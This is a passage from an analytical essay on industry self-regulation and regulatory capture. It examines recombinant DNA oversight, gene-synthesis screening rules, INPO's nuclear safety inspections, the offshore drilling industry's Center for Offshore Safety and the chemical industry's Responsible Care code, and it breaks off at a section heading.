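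Two other facts count against a simple story of capture. In December 1978 the government added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists, so much of the loosening happened under a broader committee than the one that wrote the strict rules. The committee also did not give scientists everything they asked for. In 1981 David Baltimore, an Asilomar organizer, and his colleague Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

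### What the scientists left out

People often hold up the Asilomar conference as a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which introduces a study of Asilomar that Katja Grace wrote for the institute, notes that some cite it as a success by scientists who saw a danger coming and acted first. The conference's defenders can point to the pause that everyone observed and the absence of any known disaster since.

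Critics object that the scientists chose which issues to consider. The Asilomar statement covers accidents, but not deliberate misuse or the ethics of altering living things, and the scientists who set these limits had the most to lose from a wider debate. The gap remained in June 1982, when NIH's committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had joined that treaty but was secretly running a large weapons program at the time. A ban in NIH's rules would not have stopped that program, but the vote shows how narrowly the committee understood its job. When scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, the organizers made biological weapons one of the main themes, and participants argued over whether anyone should build "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules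 would be mirror images of natural ones.

The public had more influence outside Washington. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held hearings on Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory. It asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a review board of local residents. After months of listening to both sides, the board recommended letting the work proceed under NIH's rules with some extra safeguards, and early in 1977 the council made this a city ordinance that also covered private laboratories. Fredrickson considered the prospect of different rules in every town one of the most serious threats of the period, but the Cambridge residents settled on rules close to the scientists' own.

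Congress came close to passing a national law. Members introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, and a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could extend the Guidelines to every laboratory. In February 1977, leading scientists read passages from the proposed legislation at NIH, including its heavy penalties. Scientists and their organizations then appealed strongly to Congress, and by Fredrickson's account legislators gradually lost enthusiasm. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

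This meets part of the test that Carpenter and Moss set for capture. The scientists set out to stop the bills and plausibly succeeded. NIH, which both regulated and funded them, wanted much the same thing, and Fredrickson was pleased that Congress no longer needed to act. The test also requires harm to the public, which is missing here. Some of the bills would have halted the research until someone had assessed the risks, and with hindsight that would have delayed useful medicines for little gain in safety. A better candidate for public harm is the failure of a 1980 bill that would only have required private laboratories to tell the government about their work. The bill would have closed an obvious gap at little cost to companies, but Johnson records no campaign against it.

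### Did the rules work, or was the risk small?

Decades without a disaster prove little on their own, because a dangerous technology under good rules and a harmless one under any rules would both have that record. What happened after the rules were loosened is better evidence. If strict containment had been preventing accidents, some should have appeared after 1981, when most experiments no longer needed it, but none is known. The ordinary experiments were probably never very dangerous.

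This doesn't make the caution a mistake, since nobody knew it in 1974. It is also weak evidence about the experiments that the scientists wanted to defer, such as those with the most dangerous microbes, because these did not get the same freedom. It also means that the scientists' shared interest in safety was never tested hard. They accepted a short pause and a few years of strict rules, which they could relax as the fears faded. Had the danger been real, they would have had to give up valuable work for decades, while competitors in industry had no obligation to do the same. Even so, by the spring of 1976, little more than a year after the conference, Fredrickson saw the voluntary Asilomar agreements losing influence over scientists, which was one reason he hurried to issue the Guidelines.

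### Gene-synthesis companies agree on a protocol

By the 2000s a laboratory could order custom DNA from a company. The main worry was now that a customer might want to do harm, a question Asilomar had left out. A few companies began to screen orders voluntarily by comparing the sequences with those of known pathogens.

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that gene-synthesis companies helped write the rules partly to make sure that any government requirements would be sensible. A 2004 law had made it a serious crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, but defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless virus used as the vaccine. Companies feared committing a felony by filling a legitimate order. In 2006 seven of them formed a consortium to coordinate their security practices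 and lobby for better rules. It relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 the industry nearly settled on a weaker standard. A group of German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would examine worrying orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed a fully automated check, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics pointed out that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and by September its backers had withdrawn the proposal. In November the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol much like the German one. The trade magazine GEN reported that the five founders made 80% of all synthesized genes.

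Under the IGSC protocol, members compare every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public sequence databases, and a human expert reviews any worrying match. They also check who the customer is, keep records for eight years, and refuse and report suspicious orders. Membership is voluntary, and the protocol doesn't bind companies outside the consortium.

Members pay for this in a market where customers compare prices. The cost of making DNA has kept falling while the cost of expert staff has risen, and *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* concludes that companies that screen are finding it harder to compete with those that don't. A $50 expert review would add 5% to the cost of a $1,000 order, but 50% if the same DNA later cost $100. An attack using synthetic DNA would hurt every company, and Epstein and colleagues believe the whole industry knows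 this. But as in the earlier example of the ten companies, each one gains by leaving the expense of screening to the others.

### How the government adopted the protocol and then went beyond it

In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that the government mandate common screening standards and require federally funded researchers to buy from compliant companies. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services published its draft eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol, and the final version in 2010. The guidance was largely consistent with the IGSC's protocol, and the department acknowledged that it had worked with existing industry protocols in mind. Some in the industry complained that the government's standard was lower than their own.

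Governments also borrowed directly from the consortium. A 2022 California law required the state university system to buy synthetic genes from suppliers with safeguards, and to consider using the IGSC's criteria. But industry opposed some mandates. In 2021, a Maryland legislator proposed certifying suppliers and fining those that operated without a certificate. The Maryland Tech Council opposed the bill, partly because it wanted federal rules instead of rules that differed by state, and the bill was withdrawn.

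Federal requirements came in 2024, when a Biden White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, starting in April 2025. The IGSC revised its protocol to match. But suppliers only had to attest to their own compliance, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticized this for allowing dangerous gaps. Two agencies were supposed to develop ways of checking suppliers but had not finished when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. That May, Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House whether one existed, and Epstein and colleagues found researchers unsure which rules applied to them.

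The replacement came on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stricter system, which takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers to federally funded researchers will need certification and must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the suppliers itself. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The system retains some industry practices, including eight years of record-keeping, but the government no longer has to rely on suppliers' own assurances that they comply.

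The policy still depends on federal research funding, as the Guidelines did in 1976, so it also doesn't cover research funded in other ways. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that this is a quarter of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that sells only to privately funded customers can keep undercutting its competitors.

The larger companies want Congress to close this gap. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organize. Stigler would have been suspicious of an industry that asks for regulation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) favors a mandate but warns that it could entrench the big suppliers.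 AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* even recommends writing into law what responsible companies already do.

The companies clearly have a self-interest in these rules, but it mostly matches the public interest. Companies that skip screening have lower costs because other people bear the risk, so requiring everyone to screen removes an unfair advantage. A mandate could still hurt competition if, for example, small suppliers had to build their own screening systems. Free screening software already exists, and Mehta and Hopkins recommend public NIST standards and a larger market of outside screening firms to keep the cost of entry down. A mandate could also send customers to cheaper suppliers abroad. That risk will shrink if the European Union passes its proposed Biotech Act, which would require screening and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's global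 revenue, but Britain's guidance is still voluntary.

Bills that would cover the whole American market were pending in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Until one passes, a later administration can rewrite the policy on its own, and NIST will do its testing only if it has the money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to require the testing by law and extend it to every company that sells synthetic DNA.

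## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, and the attempt to copy their institute offshore

The gene-synthesis companies agreed on a good standard but could not impose it on competitors that ignored it. American nuclear utilities went further, and since 1979 have run a private institute that inspects every commercial reactor in the country, grades each site and has helped force out executives who resisted it. If a shared fear of disaster can make self-regulation work in any industry, it should work in this one.

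### Why the utilities founded INPO

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation got out. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake. Nothing melted because Davis-Besse was running at low power. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

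Utilities at the time had little to do with each other's plants, and officials remembered each company as an "island unto itself", according to *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's (1994) history of how the industry changed after the accident. The accident made the executives see that the public would judge them together. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". As in the earlier example of the ten companies, one company's disaster harms them all. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain why this fits nuclear power so well. Electricity can come from other sources, so a frightened country can close all its reactors. Banks don't face the threat of a total shutdown, because governments think they cannot do without a financial sector.

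The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The founders considered a board of outsiders but dropped the idea because, according to Taylor and Wolak, the industry would not have accepted such a board as legitimate. Utility chief executives took the seats instead.

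### How INPO puts pressure on its members

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, briefly describes INPO's methods and considers INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. At the time, INPO had about 400 employees and a yearly budget of about $100 million. It oversaw 104 reactors at 66 sites and inspected each site every two years.

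About 20 people carry out an INPO inspection. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest work at other companies' plants and join for that one visit. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and another week or two writing and reviewing their findings. They watch the crew handle simulated emergencies and look at maintenance, engineering and training. INPO discourages checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim for mere compliance. Many of the inspectors run similar reactors themselves, which removes much of the information asymmetry that government inspectors face. INPO also pays industry salaries, which a public agency usually can't.

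INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them everyone's grades. One executive told Rees that those with ones receive praise and puff up, while those with fours and fives sit through a frank discussion of their problems. The executive called this "management by embarrassment". At the time of the Deepwater Horizon commission's inquiry, about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

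Well-rated sites also cost less to insure. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual company, so the utilities it insures own it and share its losses. It may look at the grades in INPO's office. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. But this insurance covers the utility's own losses, such as plant damage and decontamination. A separate law limits what nuclear operators owe the public after an accident, so the premiums don't make up for the gap in incentives that Shavell described.

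INPO has no legal power to close a plant. It faced its hardest early test at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO inspected again, sent stern letters and met the company's executives, but did not get the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and in 1988 the company's top executives lost their jobs.

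This showed the NRC's power at least as much as INPO's, though people in the industry took it as proof of INPO's. INPO had spent more than two years trying to persuade the company, and the executives left only after the NRC had stopped their plant from earning money. The two bodies still depend on each other. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC has about ten times INPO's budget and can enforce changes that INPO can only urge.

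INPO shows the grades only to utility executives and site managers, and to the insurer on its yearly visit. At first it sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst plants. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them tactful and restrained. They were written that way because chief executives were nervous about what might happen if blunt criticism got out. INPO later began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its inspectors became franker. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, listed confidentiality among the things that hold members accountable, along with grades, peer pressure and insurance rates. Confidentiality holds members accountable to each other, but the public has to trust that INPO is as tough in private as it is supposed to be.

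### How much of the better safety record is due to INPO?

American reactors run much better than they did in the 1970s. Taylor and Wolak report that the average reactor produced less than half of its maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so owners rarely idle one by choice, and low output mostly reflects breakdowns and long repairs. Unplanned shutdowns were already becoming rarer before Three Mile Island, but the decline sped up afterwards and was largest at the plants that had been most at risk of them. INPO's own index, which combines output with safety measures such as automatic shutdowns, almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. The Deepwater Horizon commission adds that the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s.

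INPO's share of the credit is hard to estimate because every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Other changes may also have helped. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident, and the utilities' joint research institute wrote standard safety guidelines. Mergers gave experienced companies more reactors to run, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 by 2012. Some states began to pay utilities more when their reactors ran more, and crews learned from practice. The large improvement at the worst plants could reflect INPO's focus on laggards, but regulators focus on them too, and plants tend to improve after a few unusually bad years anyway.

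More seriously, none of these numbers measures the risk of a meltdown. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another one. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,500 chance of melting down each year, there would be only about a 5% chance of such a clean record, so the risk is probably lower than 1 in 1,500. But if the risk were 1 in 4,500, there would be a 37% chance of the same record. At that rate, a country with a hundred reactors would average about one meltdown every 45 years, which few people would call safe.

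### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, while the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was shut for refuelling and inspection, workers found a hole in the lid of the steel vessel that holds the reactor's core. The hole was about 100 millimetres by 130, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the reaction, had leaked through cracked tubes and evaporated. The acid left behind had eaten through 165 millimetres of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about 6 millimetres thick to hold the cooling water in. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

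NRC investigators found that signs of the corrosion had been there since at least 1998, and that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to recognize them. The NRC's own inspectors had also seen signs of leaks and corrosion, but GAO reports that they didn't realize how important these were or fully pass on what they knew. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted to order the plant to shut down for an inspection. FirstEnergy said the plant could safely run until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC shelved the order and settled for a shutdown on February 16. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, has criticized this as overruling the staff's judgment.

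INPO's inspectors would have visited about twice while the signs were there, if they kept to their usual schedule. An NRC task force blamed the company for neglecting safety problems and concluded that the company, the industry and the NRC had all failed to review relevant experience properly. Spreading the lessons of experience was one of the main reasons the utilities had founded INPO.

FirstEnergy had strong reasons to avoid a meltdown, and the other utilities had strong reasons to stop it from causing one. These incentives did not help, because the people in charge thought the plant was safe and knew exactly what an early shutdown would cost. Goal alignment makes a company act on the risks it recognizes, but someone else has to notice the risks it misjudges.

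The case also shows how secrecy keeps the public from judging INPO's work. INPO wrote a confidential report on the failure for other operators, and the public learned of it when someone leaked it to the press in November 2002 (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). Because INPO doesn't publish its grades, people who lived near the plant could not find out whether its inspectors had been worried or had given Davis-Besse a good mark. Publishing grades after perhaps ten years would let researchers test how well they predict trouble, without embarrassing anyone still in charge. For now, the main evidence that INPO's inspections are rigorous comes from people who work in or with the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO and the NRC inspected some plants with too little skepticism, and has asked whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial.

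### Reactors that moved into competitive markets

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of American nuclear reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. This gave economists a chance to test how the profit motive affects nuclear safety. A regulated utility can usually recover its costs from customers, while a company in a competitive market keeps whatever it saves, so many people feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

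Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. If anything, safety improved more at the reactors in competitive markets. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity. Hausman attributes this to the large profit a reactor in a competitive market makes whenever it runs, which gives its owner a strong reason to prevent faults that would stop it.

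The improvement may not be real. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion from both studies is that the sales did not make reactors measurably less safe. Neither study can isolate INPO's effect, because INPO covered every plant in the comparison.

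Safety protects profits here because an ordinary fault is expensive for the owner. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. But most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on other people, so Hausman considers the owners' own incentives inadequate. She stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and warns that an owner who expects to shut a plant for good may stop paying for repairs.

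Taylor and Wolak also warn that when afternoon electricity prices are very high, a manager who sees a worrying reading would be tempted to wait until evening before shutting the reactor down. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour. At a typical 2012 price of $55, a large reactor of 1,000 megawatts earned about $40,000 an hour above that cost. In the summer of 2011, the price in Texas reached $3,000. At that price, the same reactor would earn almost $3 million an hour.

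### Newcomers and a weaker regulator

Two of the conditions behind INPO's success are now less secure. One is oversight by the regulator, the NRC. Camacho reports that NRC chair Ho Nieh considers INPO's assessments far more intrusive than anything the NRC does, and a former NRC official says the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. At the White House's direction, the NRC has been moving resources from oversight to licensing. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend plans that include fewer plant inspections. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, reducing government oversight in this way weakens the industry's own reason to be strict.

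The other condition is that every company belongs. Dozens of companies, many started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. In April 2026 nine were taking part in a federal pilot program that aimed to have new reactors running by July 4, but only one of the nine had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Others may join later, since many developers are still years from generating electricity, and INPO was already talking to most of the leading ones. But an adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said the company could not fully commit to INPO's approach before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. That is a reasonable position for a startup, and it shows how much the voluntary system depends on the compulsory one. An accident at a startup could still turn the public against every established utility, yet INPO can't use embarrassment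 in front of peers at its annual meeting to press a chief executive who never attends.

### Why the same shared interest failed in Japan

In 2005, Japan's utilities set up a nuclear safety institute modeled on INPO. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out the power for its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The other Japanese utilities soon learned that, like American operators, they depended on each other's safety. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped, and later that year the government took control of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant.

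Yet the independent commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the accident, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, found that the industry had captured its regulators. It concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and came from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. According to its report, the government's Nuclear Safety Commission considered in the early 1990s whether plants had to prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, which later happened at Fukushima. The Nuclear Safety Commission decided that they did not, and asked the utilities to write the justification. From 2006 the regulators and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, but the regulators did not make TEPCO act. The utilities' trade federation lobbied against stricter rules, and the main regulator belonged to the ministry that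 promoted nuclear power.

Few cases come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The investigators identified what the public needed, how the rules fell short of it, and what the industry did to keep them that way.

They also explained that TEPCO resisted because it feared new requirements would interrupt its plants' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits. The industry had long assured the public that its plants were safe, and an expensive improvement would have looked like an admission that they were not. So the utilities' shared reputation gave them a reason to hide problems as well as to fix them. McCarthy's remark about hostages would have been just as true in Japan, so we can't use it to predict whether utilities will hide problems or fix them.

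The regulator probably explains much of the difference. The United States had separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1975, and an American executive who ignored INPO knew the NRC might close the plant. A comparison of two countries cannot prove this, and no American reactor has faced a tsunami like the one at Fukushima. Davis-Besse also shows that the NRC can give way to a company that doesn't want to shut down its reactor. But Japan seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In 2012 it created a regulator outside the industry ministry, and the utilities replaced their institute with one that follows INPO more closely.

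### The oil lobby that wrote drilling standards

On April 20, 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

Many of the US government's safety rules for offshore drilling had come from the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association. API's committees of engineers wrote standards and recommended practices, and the Department of the Interior adopted many of them as binding regulations. API was also the industry's main lobbyist. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the national commission that investigated the spill acknowledged API's long-standing expertise but concluded that API's lobbying had compromised it as a source of safety standards.

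People in the industry had told the commission the same thing. One said that API's proposals should have reflected best practice but increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that nearly every operator could already meet. This is understandable in an organization that works by consensus, because the least careful members also have to agree. INPO instead shows weaker companies how far they are behind the best ones. It has also turned down requests to take on issues other than safety, and the nuclear industry lobbies through a separate organization.

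API also fought rules it had not written. For years it led opposition to a plan by the offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, to make every company show that it had a complete system for managing safety and environmental risks. Britain had introduced a similar requirement after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and many companies already worked this way in the North Sea. The Interior Department made such systems compulsory only after the Macondo blowout. At the time of the blowout, its rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and did not cover the pressure test that shows whether a well is sealed. Mistakes in both the cementing and the pressure test contributed to the disaster.

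Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission took this as a sign that culture and regulation make a large difference. They probably do, but deaths at work are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout, as BP's history shows. BP reported that it had cut injuries and spills by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, after two rounds of 25% budget cuts, and one of its Alaskan pipelines leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. The company had concentrated on preventing injuries to individual workers and neglected equipment whose failure could kill many at once.

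API's opposition to the new system fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of corrosive capture fairly well. The industry acted deliberately, the regulator held back for years, and the commission thought the public was worse off. The chapter doesn't establish how much of the delay API caused, since agencies also postpone rules for their own reasons.

### Why the commission wanted an INPO for oil

The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute, with inspectors, audits and the support of chief executives. It thought the main conditions were in place. One company's blowout had hurt them all, as the government's temporary ban on deepwater drilling showed. The companies could afford a good institute, and the government was unlikely ever to match their expertise because it could not match their salaries. The government could also require membership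 from any company that wanted to drill in federal waters, because the oil there belongs to the public.

The offshore industry also lacked other conditions that the nuclear industry had. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling rigs move between different kinds of rock and use technology that keeps changing. Oil companies compete on that technology, so they may not want a rival's engineers on board as inspectors. They also worried that working together on safety could expose them to antitrust claims. Offshore installations far outnumbered nuclear sites, and their owners ranged from global corporations to small independent firms. The commission noted, though, that the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, so the offshore industry might be able to overcome its lack of unity.

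The Macondo spill cost BP tens of billions of dollars. Only a handful of companies could pay for an accident like that, and the rest, including the small firms, were judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Federal law also capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, with exceptions such as gross negligence. When Congress considered raising the cap, the independents objected that they could not afford the insurance, and the effort stalled.

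For these reasons the commission wanted the institute to supplement a stronger government regulator, never to replace it. The commission cited how electric utilities had handled coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power plants. After political opposition blocked regulation, the industry managed the ash under a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear reactors and belongs to INPO, so the same organization could be watched closely for one hazard and hardly at all for another.

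The commission stressed that the new institute had to operate apart from API, because an advocacy organization that had opposed safety reforms could not credibly police its own members.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

In 2011 API founded the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization. The center adopted some of INPO's aims, including shared lessons and outside checks, but it lacks most of what makes INPO effective.

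| | INPO | What the commission wanted | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the industry's lobby | Separate organization | Separate from API | Part of API |
| Who inspects | Its own staff and employees of other utilities | Its own staff and experts on loan from companies | Audit firms that the company hires |
| Who learns a company's results | Fellow chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the NRC | The company's board and its insurers | The company and, for legally required audits, the regulator |
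| Pressure to join | Insurance, peers and the NRC | Possibly a condition for drilling in federal waters | Voluntary |

The audits mostly examine a company's safety management system, using a practice that API wrote. The commission had considered an earlier version of that practice a reasonable starting point, as long as the institute updated it quickly and measured companies against the best in the world. An audit can find a missing procedure, but it is less likely than a two-week visit from people who run similar equipment to find that a crew has stopped following one or that its managers have become complacent.

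The lack of another spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon in American waters is weak evidence that the center works. The Gulf had also gone three decades without a major spill before 2010, even though companies reported 79 losses of well control, in which oil or gas flowed uncontrolled, between 1996 and 2009 alone. The government also strengthened its own rules after the disaster, so the center would deserve only part of the credit for any improvement. The center publishes yearly safety figures, but it pools its members' data, so outsiders can't tell from them which companies are dangerous or whether members do better than other firms.

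The center has nevertheless gained some official authority. Since 2013, federal rules have required offshore operators to have their safety management systems audited by a team led by an accredited outside firm. The Interior Department's offshore safety bureau approved the center as the body that accredits those firms, so the government again relies on part of API to help enforce its safety rules.

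## Chemical makers' code of conduct, and an experiment with independent auditors

Only some American chemical companies signed up to the industry's code of conduct, so researchers can compare members with non-members, which they can't do with INPO. Since 1987 factories have also had to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not their owners signed.

### Bhopal and Responsible Care

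In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In the industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole.

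At the end of the 1980s, the chemical industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care program. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the industry in 45 countries had its own versions. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people consider untrustworthy, unable to control themselves or inherently unsafe.

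*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the American program worked in its first decade. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, the use of products and emergency planning with neighbors. The codes mostly required procedures and left the results up to the companies. The pollution code required "ongoing" reductions in waste but did not specify their size, so a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

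The association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, and each had to adopt Responsible Care to remain a member. Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent in the results, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the results, whereas nuclear operators inspect each other's plants. A member of the association's board described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish each other.

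Members did not reliably meet even the requirements that were easy to check. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe how the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organization, called 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only about one in ten answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but these did not look for violations of the law. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

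### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied emissions reported between 1987 and 1996 by 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and its branch of the industry.

The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. They also polluted more than similar companies. This could be adverse selection, in which a program attracts the least desirable participants. A company with a poor record can use membership as cover, pointing to the code after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Outsiders also find it harder to tell which members are dangerous when all of them carry the same label. But dirty companies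 also had the most to learn from the program, so their joining doesn't prove bad faith. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

If companies had joined to learn, members should have improved faster than non-members after joining. King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They found no evidence in either analysis that membership helped.

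The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned critics' attention towards the companies outside it. If so, the program did some good that a comparison between members and non-members would not show, though little of the reduction came from members.

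Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that King and Lenox had not dealt properly with companies' choice to join. If companies join because they are struggling to reduce pollution, simply comparing members with non-members will make the program look worse than it is. The two economists therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, pressure from New Jersey regulators might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed.

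An early draft of their study found no reduction in pollution on average. The final version, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year in that period, so the increase offset about four years of reductions.

That estimate depends on the assumption that pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect in Louisiana. A company that has to spend heavily on one plant might neglect another, which would make membership look more harmful than it was. The evidence that the program failed to reduce its members' pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

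### What the code did for the industry's reputation

Responsible Care seems to have done more for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), treat this reputation as a commons, which any one company can damage for the rest. They found that after a major crisis, an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more than before. This harm shrank after the industry created Responsible Care.

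If the other companies had become safer, people may have been right to blame them less. But the code may also have reassured people who didn't know that nobody enforced it. King and Lenox point out that fishermen can protect their commons only by catching fewer fish, while a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think. When this works, companies also have less reason to police each other, because one company's accident does less harm to the rest.

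### Did members have fewer accidents?

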